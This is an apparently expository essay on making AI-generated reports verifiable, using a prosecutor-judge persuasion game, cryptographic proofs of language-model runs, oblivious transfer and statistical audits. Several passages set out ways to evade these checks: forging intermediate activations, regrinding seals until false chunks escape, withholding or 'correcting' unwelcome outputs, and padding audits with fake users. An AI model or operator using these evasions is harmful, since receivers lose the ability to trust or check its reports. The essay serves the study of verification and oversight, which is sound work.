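Kwon and Fan (2025), in *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, show how to prove that a random draw was carried out correctly. The exponential mechanism gives each possible answer a segment of a line, with a length that depends on how close the answer is to the true median. A random number picks a point on the line, and the segment containing that point determines the answer. With up to 7,000 records, making the proof took minutes and checking it took less than a second. But the people who supply the records also supply the random numbers, and Kwon and Fan assume that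 these people are honest.

*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) describes the system that most resembles a report from a single sender. A smart meter measures a household's electricity use, and an app randomizes the reading before sending it to the power company. The meter signs the reading because someone may have tampered with the app. The app then proves, without revealing the reading, that its message follows from a signed reading and a random number it made jointly with the company. Making the proof took less than two seconds, checking it took 5 to 7 milliseconds, and each message needed 200 to 485 bytes.

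The meter's signature shows that the sealed state is the number the meter measured, which the zero-knowledge proof takes as given. An AI system's finding that a defendant is innocent has no such signature.

### Proving what a language model did

The operator could at least prove that the announced model reached this finding from the recorded file. An auditor with the weights can check this by replaying the run, but a judge without them would need a proof that covers the model's billions of multiplications. Producing that proof takes far more computation than proving a draw from a small table.

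In September 2026, Lim and Yong measured in *Seal, Then Sample* how long it takes to prove one complete run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The proof took 21 minutes on a large server, even though the model could handle only eight tokens at a time. Their method reduces this time by proving only part of the calculation.

The operator divides the run into chunks, about two for each layer of the model, and seals the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. Some chunks are then picked at random for the operator to prove. The operator also always proves the first and last chunks, which ties the proof to the prompt and the answer.

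| | TinyLlama, complete | TinyLlama, sampled | Llama-2-70B, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks proved | 47 of 47 | 7 of 47 | 5 of 163 |
| Time to seal and prove | 1,256 s | 277 s | 1,259 s |
| Size of proof | 26 MiB | 1.8 MiB | 4.3 MiB |
| Time to check | 17.7 s | 1.7 s | 46.3 s |
| Chance of covering one false chunk | 100% | 11% | 1.9% |

The times exclude running the model itself, which has to use whole-number arithmetic for the proof to work. Running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 13.5 hours on a machine with two terabytes of memory, after 5.4 hours of one-time preparation. The run was limited to eight tokens, far too few for a case file.

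At 1.9% coverage, the proof would probably miss a cheat. Suppose the operator wants the model to find an innocent defendant guilty. Partway through the run, they could replace the model's intermediate numbers with those from a run on a guilty defendant's file, then compute the rest honestly. Only the chunk just before the replacement would be false, and the proof would cover it with probability 3/161. Lim and Yong calculate that even if every run were audited, a fine would have to be about 54 times the gain to deter cheating at these odds. If the conviction were worth $1,000 to the operator, the fine would have to be about $54,000.

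An operator can save money by proving several requests together, because the cost depends much more on the size of the model than on the length of the text. Proving twelve short TinyLlama requests together took 182 seconds, or about 15 seconds each, while proving one alone took 99 seconds. But all twelve share the same random choice of chunks, so the judge doesn't get twelve separate chances to catch cheating.

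With this method, the model always picks its most likely token, so there is no random draw to prove. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge and may leak information about the weights. The whole-number version of TinyLlama chose the same next token as the original only 85% of the time, so an operator would have to name that version in the announced rule. Lim and Yong state these limits, though they work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to deploy the method.

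A more urgent problem is that the seals use BN254, the curve Halvorsen says today's computers can attack. Someone who broke it could forge a proof for any chunk, so an operator would need to switch to a different kind of seal first.

Even with secure seals, the operator must not be able to influence which chunks they have to prove. In the timed runs, a hash of the seals determined the chunks, so a dishonest operator could change a seal and try again. Lim and Yong tested this attack on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They falsified the numbers between two chunks, which made both chunks false, and changed the seal until neither had to be proved.

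| Random chunks proved, out of 25 | Chance of catching the cheat in one attempt | Average attempts to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.35 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.00 |

Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so even with ten random chunks the cheat escaped detection in under 40 milliseconds on average. If the choice of chunks depends on a beacon pulse published after the sealing, the cheat gets only one attempt. Lim and Yong's software can use such a pulse, but the software doesn't stop an operator from registering several sets of seals for one request and picking the luckiest. As with sealed seeds, the clerk would have to accept only one set per case and record it before the pulse is published.

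## Keeping the drawn message from the sender

A zero-knowledge proof lets the judge check a report as soon as it arrives, but the prosecutor still sees the word first and can send nothing if the word is "innocent". Azar addresses this by giving the drawn message to the receiver and keeping it from the sender.

### When silence helps the sender

The prosecutor gains nothing by withholding a message as long as the judge treats silence as "innocent", but the judge can't do that when silence has other causes. Suppose half of all cases go unreported for reasons unrelated to guilt, such as lost files. Of 100 defendants, 50 then get no report, and 15 of those are guilty. The other 50 get 30 "guilty" messages and 20 "innocent" ones. If the prosecutor hides those 20, 70 defendants have no report, and the judge's belief that any one of them is guilty falls only from 0.30 to 15/70, or about 0.21.

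If the judge can only convict or acquit, this still changes nothing, because she acquits at either belief. But suppose she can also keep a case open, and that an open case is worth a quarter as much to the prosecutor as a conviction. The result then depends on how suspicious she must be to keep a case open.

| Belief she needs to keep a case open | He hides nothing, and she knows it | He hides every "innocent", and she knows it |
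|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 convicted, 50 open, 20 acquitted | 30 convicted, 70 open |
| 0.25 | 30 convicted, 50 open, 20 acquitted | 30 convicted, 70 acquitted |

At 0.20, the prosecutor gains by hiding messages even though the judge sees through it. At 0.25, being able to hide them hurts him, even if he is honest. If the judge kept a case open whenever she heard nothing, he would gain by hiding every "innocent". She therefore can't trust silence and acquits whenever she hears nothing, whether or not he has hidden anything, so he loses his 50 open cases.

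Silence often has many possible causes. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials that were due to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only 41% reported within the one-year deadline, so a missing result is weak evidence that a drug failed.

### What Azar requires

Azar starts from an imaginary go-between that both sides trust. It tells the sender the state, draws a message by the announced rule, hands the message to the receiver, and tells the sender nothing more. Azar calls this receiver-private certified persuasion. A real protocol, in which two computers simply exchange data, has to meet four requirements to count as a replacement:

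- Completeness: if both sides follow the protocol, the receiver gets a message with the promised odds.
- Soundness: a cheating sender can't get her to accept messages with different odds.
- Selective disclosure: the receiver learns nothing about the state beyond what her message implies.
- Receiver privacy: the sender learns nothing about the message beyond what the state and the rule already imply.

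The test for the last two is whether someone could fake the record of the exchange. If a person who knows only the message can write a record that no feasible computation can distinguish from the real one, then the receiver can't have learned anything else from the real one. The same test applies to the sender, with the state in place of the message.

The rule always gives the same word for a guilty defendant, so the prosecutor always knows it. Receiver privacy therefore matters only when the defendant is innocent. The zero-knowledge report violates receiver privacy because the prosecutor works out the word himself before sending it.

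No protocol can force a sender to take part, so Azar also defines a version with public abort. After learning the state, the sender chooses whether to continue, and the receiver sees if he stops. If he continues, the protocol draws a message and sends it only to her. His decision to stop can therefore depend on the state but not on the drawn message.

Hiding the draw is enough to help the prosecutor whose judge needs a belief of 0.25. If the defendant is innocent, continuing gives the prosecutor a 3/7 chance of a conviction. He prefers that to an open case, which is worth a quarter of a conviction to him, so he always continues. The judge can then return her belief at silence to 0.30, which is above 0.25, and the 50 unreported cases stay open. But if an open case were worth more than 3/7 of a conviction, he would stay silent about every innocent defendant even with the draw hidden.

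### Two strings and one hidden bit

Oblivious transfer hides a draw from the sender. The sender holds two messages, and the receiver picks one. The receiver learns that message and nothing about the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver picked. In random oblivious transfer, the sender gets two random strings of bits, and the receiver gets one of them, chosen at random, along with its number, 0 or 1.

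Azar's main theorem is that receiver-private certified persuasion and random oblivious transfer are equivalent, meaning that anyone who has one can build the other.

Persuasion becomes random oblivious transfer when the state is a pair of random strings, say 101 (string 0) and 011 (string 1), and the sender learns both. The reporting rule flips a fair coin to choose 0 or 1 and sends the receiver the string with that number. If the coin gives 1, the receiver's message is "string 1 is 011". Receiver privacy keeps the sender from learning how the coin landed, and selective disclosure keeps the receiver from learning string 0.

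The first step in the other direction is to let the receiver choose which message she gets. Suppose the sender has two messages of his own, 110 (message 0) and 001 (message 1), and the receiver wants message 0. They can use the random strings as keys. Adding a string to a message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, encrypts the message, and adding the same string again recovers it.

1. The receiver holds string 1 but wants message 0. Because the numbers differ, she tells the sender to swap the keys.
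2. He locks message 1 with string 0, which gives 001 + 101 = 100, and message 0 with string 1, which gives 110 + 011 = 101. He sends both results.
3. She adds her string to the second one and gets 101 + 011 = 110, the message she wanted.

He can't tell from her request to swap which message she wants, because as far as he knows she was equally likely to hold either string. She can't unlock the other message because she has never seen the string 101.

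Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that oblivious transfer is enough for secure two-party computation, in which two parties jointly compute any feasible function of their private data and each learns only their own result. Azar's go-between computes one such function, so the two parties can replace it with a secure computation protocol. If they follow the protocol, their payoffs match those of ordinary Bayesian persuasion up to a negligible error.

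### Seven slips for the judge

The prosecutor's rule is simple enough to run directly on oblivious transfer, using a method designed for opinion polls. In *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*, Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa consider surveys on subjects like drug use and tax evasion, where respondents protect themselves by telling the truth with a known probability, say 75%, and otherwise lying. In a political poll, a respondent who refuses to lie gives their own opinion extra weight. A respondent who can see that the next answer will be a lie can also break off the interview, which is the same trick as hiding an "innocent".

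In one of their protocols, the respondent prepares a set of answers in the right proportions, such as three true and one false, and the interviewer fetches one by oblivious transfer, so the respondent doesn't find out which one was fetched.

The prosecutor would prepare seven slips for the judge. He would mark all seven "guilty" if the defendant is guilty, or three "guilty" and four "innocent" if the defendant is innocent. The judge would then pick a position from 1 to 7 and fetch that slip herself.

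He locks each slip with a different key. The judge first sends him numbers that conceal her position, σ. He uses them to make the keys, so that the key to slip i is a number she can compute, multiplied by g^((i − σ)s), where g is a public number and s is a random number he keeps secret. At her position the extra factor is g⁰, which is 1. At every other position the factor is a random number that she can't remove.

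The prosecutor also has to prove that he filled in the slips correctly. Ambainis and colleagues lock each slip with a Pedersen commitment, using the key as the salt, so that he can give an OR proof that the slip holds a 0 for "innocent" or a 1 for "guilty". He commits to his finding in the same way, as 0 or 1, and proves that the slips add up to 3 plus four times the finding, which makes three "guilty" slips for an innocent defendant and seven for a guilty one.

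The prosecutor should shuffle the slips. If the judge knew that the "guilty" ones always came first, she could take slip 7 and learn the truth every time. She should choose at random, because a prosecutor who expected her to take slip 1 would always put a "guilty" slip there.

The polling protocols also have more efficient versions that don't hide the outcome from the respondent. Ambainis and colleagues suggest using these by default and switching to the private versions if too many people quit partway through. A court could likewise start with zero-knowledge reports and use the slips only if too many reports go missing.

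The judge's privacy depends on a computation being hard. A prosecutor who could do it fast enough would learn her position before sending the slips, and could again hide an "innocent". Azar notes that oblivious transfer can also use lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Lattice-based transfer has been the safer choice since Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings in December 2026.

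### Does withholding require all this?

Azar's theorem establishes what it takes to hide a message from the sender. It doesn't show that hiding is the only way to stop withholding, because the definition it uses already includes receiver privacy. Azar therefore goes further than the theorem in concluding that the message must be hidden wherever the sender must not be able to tamper with it. The proof also uses a reporting rule built for the purpose, with two random strings as the state, so it doesn't settle whether a rule as simple as the prosecutor's needs equally powerful tools.

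Game theorists have met a similar obstacle. In some games, players do better if a trusted device privately advises each of them what to do. Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* cites an earlier result that, for interesting classes of such advice, any protocol that replaces the device can also be used to build oblivious transfer.

One solution is to make the advice public and have each player put a deposit into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. After the game, each player tells the contract whether the other followed the advice, and a player whose opponent reports a breach loses the deposit. The method works only for advice that can't be changed to make one player better off without making the other worse off.

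The prosecutor could forfeit a deposit whenever a report failed to arrive, as he would for refusing to open a seal. This works well when reports rarely go missing by accident. If half of them did, most forfeited deposits would come from prosecutors who had hidden nothing.

### Secret tests and selective proof

Even a sender who can't see the draw may be able to gather more evidence and show only what helps him. Dai and colleagues seem to disagree with Arieli and Stewart about whether this keeps him from getting his full commitment payoff. In both models, he can hide test results but can't forge them.

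An example from Dai and colleagues can be adapted to the courtroom. Suppose the judge can acquit, convict on a lesser charge or convict on the full charge, and the prosecutor gets 0, 2 or 3 points respectively. The judge needs a belief in guilt of at least 1/3 to convict on the lesser charge and 2/3 on the full one. With the usual prior of 0.3, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's best public test reports "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 60 of the innocent. The judge's belief after a "guilty" report is then exactly 1/3, so she convicts all 90 on the lesser charge and the prosecutor gets 180 points.

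Now suppose that half of all prosecutors can secretly run one more test, which settles whether the defendant is guilty. They show the result when it proves guilt, turning 2 points into 3, and hide it otherwise. Of the 90 defendants with a "guilty" result, 15 now come with proof. Only 15 of the other 75 are guilty, so the judge's belief that each of them is guilty drops to 0.2, and she acquits them all. The prosecutors would do better to reveal everything from the start, which earns 90 points, but they can't get back to 180.

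The problem is the belief of 1/3, which Dai and colleagues call non-credible because the sender could gain by proving one of the states that are still possible. They study settings in which the sender always wants a higher action and the receiver chooses higher actions when she thinks the state is higher. In these settings, the sender is guaranteed his full commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about how many extra tests he can run, if and only if his best rule produces no non-credible beliefs. The original prosecutor's best rule produces none. The sender can also get close to the full payoff if the receiver is nearly certain how many extra tests he can run.

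Arieli and Stewart seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their sender runs every test in private, with no public test to start from, and can still get the full commitment payoff under two conditions. He must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a punishment, meaning a response that is at least as bad for him in every state as anything she would do under his best rule. Acquittal is such a punishment in the three-verdict courtroom, so by their theorem the prosecutor can get his 180 points.

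The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about how the judge treats evidence she didn't expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she may believe anything after a surprise. She can even acquit a defendant whose guilt the prosecutor has just proved, and this threat stops the prosecutor from showing the proof. Dai and colleagues require her to accept what the evidence establishes.

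When Arieli and Stewart add that requirement, the punishment also has to make sense given the evidence. Their condition then coincides with credibility for a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, and the conflict disappears. It is hard to imagine a judge acquitting people because the prosecutor has proved them guilty, so the more pessimistic result is the better guide here.

Sensible punishments do exist in other settings. Arieli and Stewart describe a buyer who gathers evidence about how much a product is worth to him and shows some of it to a monopolist. The monopolist can respond to unexpected evidence by assuming the highest value consistent with it and charging that price, which leaves the buyer with no gain. Under this threat, the buyer does as well as if he could bind himself to a disclosure rule.

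Arieli and Stewart also calculate how often a sender can be honestly silent, because he couldn't run any test, and still get his full payoff. If he cares only about the receiver's action, he can still get it as long as, in every state, the probability that he can't run a test is no higher than the probability that his best rule leads to his least favorite action. The original prosecutor's best rule never leads to the acquittal of a guilty person, so he can't get his full payoff if he is sometimes unable to run a test.

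With a prior of 1/2 and the three verdicts above, the prosecutor loses nothing if a third of cases get no report by accident. Suppose there are 60 defendants, half of them guilty, and 20 get no report by accident, 10 guilty and 10 innocent. The prosecutor stays silent about 10 more, all innocent. Silence then covers 10 guilty and 20 innocent people, so the judge's belief in guilt is 1/3 and she convicts on the lesser charge. The other 30 defendants are reported as "guilty", and 20 of them are, so she convicts on the full charge. A prosecutor with full commitment power would get the same verdicts. Silence replaces the weaker message here, and hiding the draw from the prosecutor would benefit nobody.

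### Paying for the wrong verdict

In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) lets the sender see the message but removes his motive to cheat. Before learning the state, the sender commits to burning money if certain combinations of state and action occur. He makes no promise about his reports.

Suppose a conviction is worth $1,000 to the prosecutor. Before each case, a lottery decides whether he must burn $1,500 if the judge convicts an innocent person. The penalty applies with probability 4/7. The prosecutor learns whether it applies, but the judge doesn't.

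If the defendant is innocent and the penalty applies, a conviction would leave the prosecutor $500 worse off, so he reports "innocent". If the defendant is innocent and the penalty doesn't apply, he reports "guilty". He always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant. The judge therefore sees the same messages as under the 3/7 rule, and the prosecutor gets his 60 convictions without ever paying the penalty. Geffner proves that a suitable lottery over penalties can match the sender's payoff from Bayesian persuasion for any finite number of states and actions. This is the sender's best equilibrium, and the judge could still ignore him.

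The prosecutor has no reason to hide or change the word, but the lottery must also be protected. If the judge learned whether the penalty applied, the prosecutor would be left with about 17 convictions, just as if she had seen the seed. The court would have to run the lottery, because the prosecutor could repeat it until no penalty came up. Somebody also has to establish the truth after the verdict, and the less often that happens, the larger the penalty has to be.

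### When a language model writes the message

A language model that writes "innocent" has already seen the word, and so has any operator who reads its output. A chat assistant that writes its own reports therefore can't meet Azar's standard, even with a sealed seed and a valid proof. This matters most where silence is normal. A court expects one report per defendant, but a shopping assistant says nothing about most products, so a customer can't tell when it has withheld an unwelcome message.

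The operator could have the model send its finding to an independent service, which would draw the word and deliver it to the customer. Azar suggests something similar for banks, with the result going directly to depositors or to a public bulletin board. This takes few resources, but the customer has to trust the service.

Sealed ready-made messages could replace the service. Nobody seems to have built such a system for a language model, so this description is inferred from the polling protocol. The model would read the case file and record its finding. Ordinary code would then fill in the seven slips, seal them and prove that they fit the finding. The judge's own device would fetch one, and neither the model nor the operator would see which word she got.

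The slips would have to look alike. If each one held a page of reasoning, the model might argue less convincingly for an innocent person's guilt than for a guilty person's. The judge could then spot the difference and learn more than the rule intends. Using single words or fixed templates avoids this problem.

The operator must not control the receiver's device either. A shopping app supplied by the operator could read the drawn message first and show a false connection error whenever the message was unwelcome to the operator.

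The judge could also abuse bad connections by claiming that hers failed and asking for a different slip, which would give her a second draw. The operator should therefore store the locked slips and resend the same ones, since her original key still opens only one of them.

The conversation can also reveal the drawn message to the assistant. If the judge asks why it thinks the defendant is guilty, her question shows which slip she opened, and the operator could then have the assistant send a "correction". Ambainis and colleagues would allow a respondent to learn the outcome once the interviewer has it. In a chat, that is safe only if the judge disregards anything more the assistant says about the case until she has given her verdict.

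## Checking frequencies over many reports

A receiver who has no seeds, seals or proofs can still check how often each report occurs. Under the 3/7 rule, about 60 of every 100 defendants should get a "guilty" report, so a judge who keeps a tally will notice if 80 do. Smaller departures take longer to detect, because even when the AI follows the rule, the count will be 55 in some batches of 100 and 65 in others.

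### How many reports it takes

Suppose the prosecutor secretly raises his rate of "guilty" from 60% to 65%. The judge needs about 820 reports to catch him 90% of the time while accusing an honest prosecutor at most 5% of the time. An honest prosecutor says "guilty" in 492 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(820 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 14. The judge accuses the prosecutor if the count reaches 516, which happens just under 5% of the time when he is honest. The dishonest prosecutor averages 533 and reaches 516 about 90% of the time.

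Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of reports she needs.

| What the prosecutor does | Share of "guilty" | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one false "guilty" per 100 cases | 61% | 20,600 |
| Flips again after 29% of "innocent" results | 65% | 820 |
| Flips again after every "innocent" result | 77% | 70 |
| Always says "guilty" | 100% | 6 |

Even the cheat in the first row matters to the judge, because it lowers her belief in guilt after a "guilty" report to 30/61, or 0.49, and she should then acquit. No realistic number of reports can rule out a departure that small. The prosecutor can help by leaving a margin. If he announces a rate of 1/5 for innocent defendants instead of 3/7, honest draws give "guilty" 44% of the time, and the judge only has to rule out an overall rate above 60%, which takes about 90 reports.

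These figures assume that 30% of defendants are guilty. If 39% were, an honest prosecutor would say "guilty" 65% of the time and appear to be cheating. If only 21% were, an honest prosecutor would say it 55% of the time, and a dishonest one could add five false reports per 100 without exceeding 60%.

The judge can avoid this problem if she later learns who was guilty. She looks only at innocent defendants and checks whether the prosecutor said "guilty" for 3/7 of them. To catch the prosecutor in the second row, who says it for half of them, she needs about 430 innocent defendants, or about 610 cases in total. But she has to learn the truth about a fair sample. Convicted people have more reason to prove their innocence than acquitted people, so a list of proven innocents will consist mostly of people the prosecutor called "guilty", even if the prosecutor was honest.

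A related test, called a calibration test, checks whether messages mean what the sender says they mean. If "guilty" stands for a 50% chance of guilt, about half of the people labeled "guilty" should turn out to be guilty. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who has to pass such a test. Truthful forecasts pass, but so can less informative ones that serve the expert better. For example, messages sent under the 3/7 rule are right on average but don't show which of the 60 are innocent.

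### Checking as the reports come in

A judge who doesn't want to wait for 820 reports can't just repeat the 5% test after each new report. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, and if she keeps testing long enough, she will accuse even an honest prosecutor.

Statisticians solve this with a sequential test, which keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each "guilty" multiplies the score by 0.65/0.60, because a dishonest prosecutor is more likely to say it, and each "innocent" multiplies it by 0.35/0.40. The judge raises the alarm if the score reaches 18 and clears the prosecutor if it falls to about 0.105. These limits give roughly the same error rates as before, but she needs only about 450 reports on average if he is cheating and 370 if he isn't.

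If she wants to watch him indefinitely, she can drop the lower limit and raise the alarm at 20. An honest prosecutor then has at most a 5% chance of ever setting it off, and one who cheats from the start sets it off after about 570 reports on average. But after 1,000 honest reports, the score is typically so low that he can send nearly 1,600 dishonest ones before it reaches 20. She can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, though this causes more false alarms over the years.

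Most users of an AI system will never collect enough reports. A shopper who gets two recommendations a week needs almost eight years to reach 820, and the operator will have replaced the model several times by then. If 410 shoppers pool two reports each, they have enough at once, but they have to know that the pool includes every report and that every shopper is real. If 533 of 820 genuine reports are "buy" where the announced rule implies 492, the operator can bring the rate down to the announced 60% by adding 68 fake shoppers who each report "don't buy" once. A public list of case numbers would make this harder.

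### Moving messages between cases

A sender can also cheat without changing the count. Lin and Liu call a reporting rule credible if, given how the receiver responds to each message, the sender can't gain by switching to another rule that produces the same totals. Their examples are universities that publish their grade distributions and rating agencies whose ratings anyone can tally. Outsiders would notice if a university gave every student an A, but not if it gave the same number of A's to different students.

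Their main example uses the prosecutor's numbers. A dealer has 100 used cars, 30 good and 70 bad, and the price is fixed. Buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the dealer could commit to a rule, he would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, and sell 60. A sale is worth 2 to him whatever the car's quality. Unlike the prosecutor, though, he cares about the state, because an unsold good car is worth 1 to him and an unsold bad one is worth nothing.

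The problem arises even with four cars. One car is good, and the dealer has promised to pass it along with one of the three bad ones.

| Car | Quality | Promised label | Dealer gets | Swapped label | Dealer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Pass | 2 | Fail | 1 |
| 2 | Bad | Pass | 2 | Pass | 2 |
| 3 | Bad | Fail | 0 | Pass | 2 |
| 4 | Bad | Fail | 0 | Fail | 0 |
| Total | | 2 passes | 4 | 2 passes | 5 |

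If the dealer swaps the labels of cars 1 and 3, he still sells two cars and also keeps the good one. The buyers expected one good car and one bad one but get two bad ones. With all 100 cars, he can fail the 30 good ones and pass 60 bad ones, which raises his payoff from 120 to 150 and leaves the totals at 60 passes and 40 fails.

Buyers who foresee this stop buying, and no other rule helps. For a message to persuade them to buy, at least half of the cars with that message would have to be good. Since only 30% of all cars are good, some other message would then have to leave buyers unwilling. The dealer could swap good cars from the first group for bad cars from the second without changing the totals. Buyers would expect this, so he sells nothing and is left with the 30 points from his good cars. Lin and Liu find a similar result when buyers bid for the cars. A dealer who could bind himself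 would reveal each car's quality and sell every car for what it is worth, but if buyers see only the totals, the dealer can do no better than reveal nothing.

To test any rule for such temptations, list some pairs of a state and the action that follows it, (θ₁, a₁) to (θₙ, aₙ), all of which occur under the rule. Then give each state the next one's action, and give the last state the first one's. The rule is credible if this never raises the sender's total payoff u:

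u(θ₁, a₁) + … + u(θₙ, aₙ) ≥ u(θ₁, a₂) + … + u(θₙ, a₁).

This condition is called cyclical monotonicity. It is sufficient because any change that preserves the totals can be broken down into such cycles, either exactly or as closely as one likes. With two states and two messages, only one swap needs checking. The dealer sells a good car and keeps a bad one, which is worth 2 + 0 = 2. Keeping the good car and selling the bad one is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so his rule fails.

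### Why the prosecutor passes

The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction, so swapping reports doesn't change his payoff. If he moves "guilty" from a guilty defendant to an innocent one, he still has 60 convictions. Lin and Liu show that for a sender like this, every rule that the receiver is willing to follow is credible. Counting the reports would then make the cryptography unnecessary, at least with enough cases.

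I would not rely on this for an AI system.

The prosecutor has no reason either to break the rule or to keep it. He could say "guilty" about the first 60 defendants and "innocent" about the other 40 without opening a file. If having a model read each file costs an operator a few cents, skipping the files saves money, and the totals are still exactly right. The judge's belief that a defendant is guilty, after hearing "guilty", would then be 0.3.

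A slight preference about whom to convict also matters. If the prosecutor gains a little more from convicting an innocent person than a guilty one, he is in the dealer's position and the judge should ignore him. If he slightly prefers to convict the guilty, he wants to keep the rule. Lin and Liu give the example of a school that gets 2 points for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Swapping a strong student's pass with a weak student's fail would lose it a point, so it keeps to its best rule. They prove that the sender's best rule is always credible when the receiver has two actions and both sides gain more from the higher action in the higher state. They also give an example with four actions in which the two sides' interests align in the same way, but the sender can't gain from any credible rule.

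*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state, his best credible payoff lies between what he would get from cheap talk and what he would get with full commitment power. The dealer gets the cheap-talk payoff, and the prosecutor gets the full-commitment payoff.

The prosecutor may also care which innocent people he convicts. Suppose ten of the 70 innocent defendants are his political rivals. An honest draw would report about four of them as guilty. He can instead report all ten as guilty, along with only 20 of the other innocent defendants, and the total stays at 60. Similarly, a shopping assistant could save its undeserved recommendations for the most expensive products.

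Counting each category separately solves this, but it takes far more data. With ten price ranges, shoppers need 820 reports in each, and even then an honest operator has a 40% chance of failing at least one of the ten tests. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, shoppers need about 1,400 reports per range, or 14,000 in total.

### Enforcing the totals with quotas

Lin and Liu assume that the receiver sees the exact distribution of messages. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows how a receiver can enforce that distribution when the same sender reports repeatedly. The receiver divides the reports into blocks and gives each message a quota. In a block of 100, she acts on 60 "guilty" messages and 40 "innocent" ones. Once the prosecutor has sent 60 "guilty" messages, she treats the rest of the block as "innocent", and if he sends 40 "innocent" messages first,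 she treats the rest as "guilty".

Honest draws rarely hit the quotas exactly, so she has to overrule about four messages in a block of 100 and about 39 in a block of 10,000, a much smaller share. With long enough blocks, a sender who cares only about her actions can do as well as he would with full commitment power, even if he never learns what she did.

If only the "guilty" quota is left at the end of a block and the prosecutor says "innocent", the judge has to convict someone she believes to be innocent. Jain uses a definition of equilibrium that allows a few such mistakes per block. Jain contrasts this with earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who require the receiver to act sensibly at every point and find that repetition then does not benefit this kind of sender. A real judge would refuse to convict to fill a quota, so the earlier result seems closer to what would happen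 in court.

When the state changes slowly, a receiver can learn more from the order of the messages. Suppose an AI system reports every day whether a machine is sound or faulty. The machine is in each state half the time, and its state stays the same from one day to the next with probability 2/3. An honest system that reveals everything repeats its previous message two thirds of the time. A system that sent the same total of each message in random order would repeat itself only half the time, and the receiver would notice. One that always said the opposite of the truth would pass, because its messages repeat just as often as honest ones. Jain proves that if the states are independent, as they presumably are for unrelated defendants, the order adds no information and the receiver can't detect any reassignment of messages that preserves the totals.

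### Rules that bind only some of the time

Counting reports restricts what a sender can do across many cases. A sender can also have partial commitment power when he is fully bound in some cases and free in others, for example when an operator follows the announced rule on most days and overrides it on the rest. A prosecutor who picks the seed in a quarter of cases is bound only in the other three quarters, and he keeps his 60 convictions by announcing a stricter rule.

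With more than two actions, the sender's payoff can fall gradually before it drops sharply. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good. It makes a small one, worth 1, if it is at least 25% sure, and otherwise none. The bank's reliability is the probability that it follows the announced rule. Otherwise the leader dictates the report, and the firm can't tell which happened.

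| Reliability | Leader's best average payoff | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At full reliability, the bank says "good" in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones. The firm is then 75% sure the economy is good after hearing "good" and invests 2, or 25% sure after hearing "bad" and invests 1. The two outcomes are equally likely. As reliability falls, the leader makes up for the dictated reports by having the bank reveal more in its official report. When reliability is two thirds, the official report has to be completely truthful. The firm then hears "good" in the third of cases where the bank is independent and the economy is good, and in the third where the leader dictates the report. The economy is good in three quarters of these cases, which is just enough for a large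 investment. Below two thirds, even a completely truthful official report can't make the firm 75% sure, and the leader does best by telling it nothing.

The firm earns most when the bank is just reliable enough to be worth listening to. A receiver may therefore gain from an adviser with less commitment power, because such an adviser has to tell her more to be believed. The paper also finds that these sudden drops rarely happen at full reliability, so a sender who is almost always bound usually loses little.

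*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) allows the sender's payoff to depend on the state. In that model, higher reliability never hurts the sender. In the standard cheap-talk game, even a small chance that the sender is bound makes both sides better off than no chance at all.

All of this requires the receiver to know the reliability, and counting reports can help her check it. If the prosecutor says he picks the seed in a quarter of cases and announces the matching rate of 5/21, 60% of reports should say "guilty". If he really picks it in a third of cases, the share rises to 64.4%, a difference she can detect with about 1,000 reports.

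### An experiment with an urn

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people behave when a promise binds only some of the time. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates and had each play 25 rounds as either sender or receiver. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

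Each round had three stages. In the commitment stage, the sender used sliders to set the probability of each message for each color, and the receiver saw these settings. In the revision stage, the sender saw the ball and could secretly change the settings for that color. In the guessing stage, the receiver got a message and guessed. The message came from the original settings with a known probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and otherwise from the revised ones. Sessions at 100% had no revision stage. Senders could lie in half of the sessions, while in the others they could send an empty message but not name the wrong color.

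This is close to the prosecutor's problem, with a prior of 1/3. A fully bound sender who can lie should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. If the sender is bound only 80% of the time, the announced rule should say "red" for just 3/8 of blue balls, because secret revisions will raise the overall share to half. Below 50%, the announced rule is worthless. For the prosecutor, the same calculation gives a limit of 4/7. This matches the earlier result that he loses everything once he controls more than 3/7 of the seeds.

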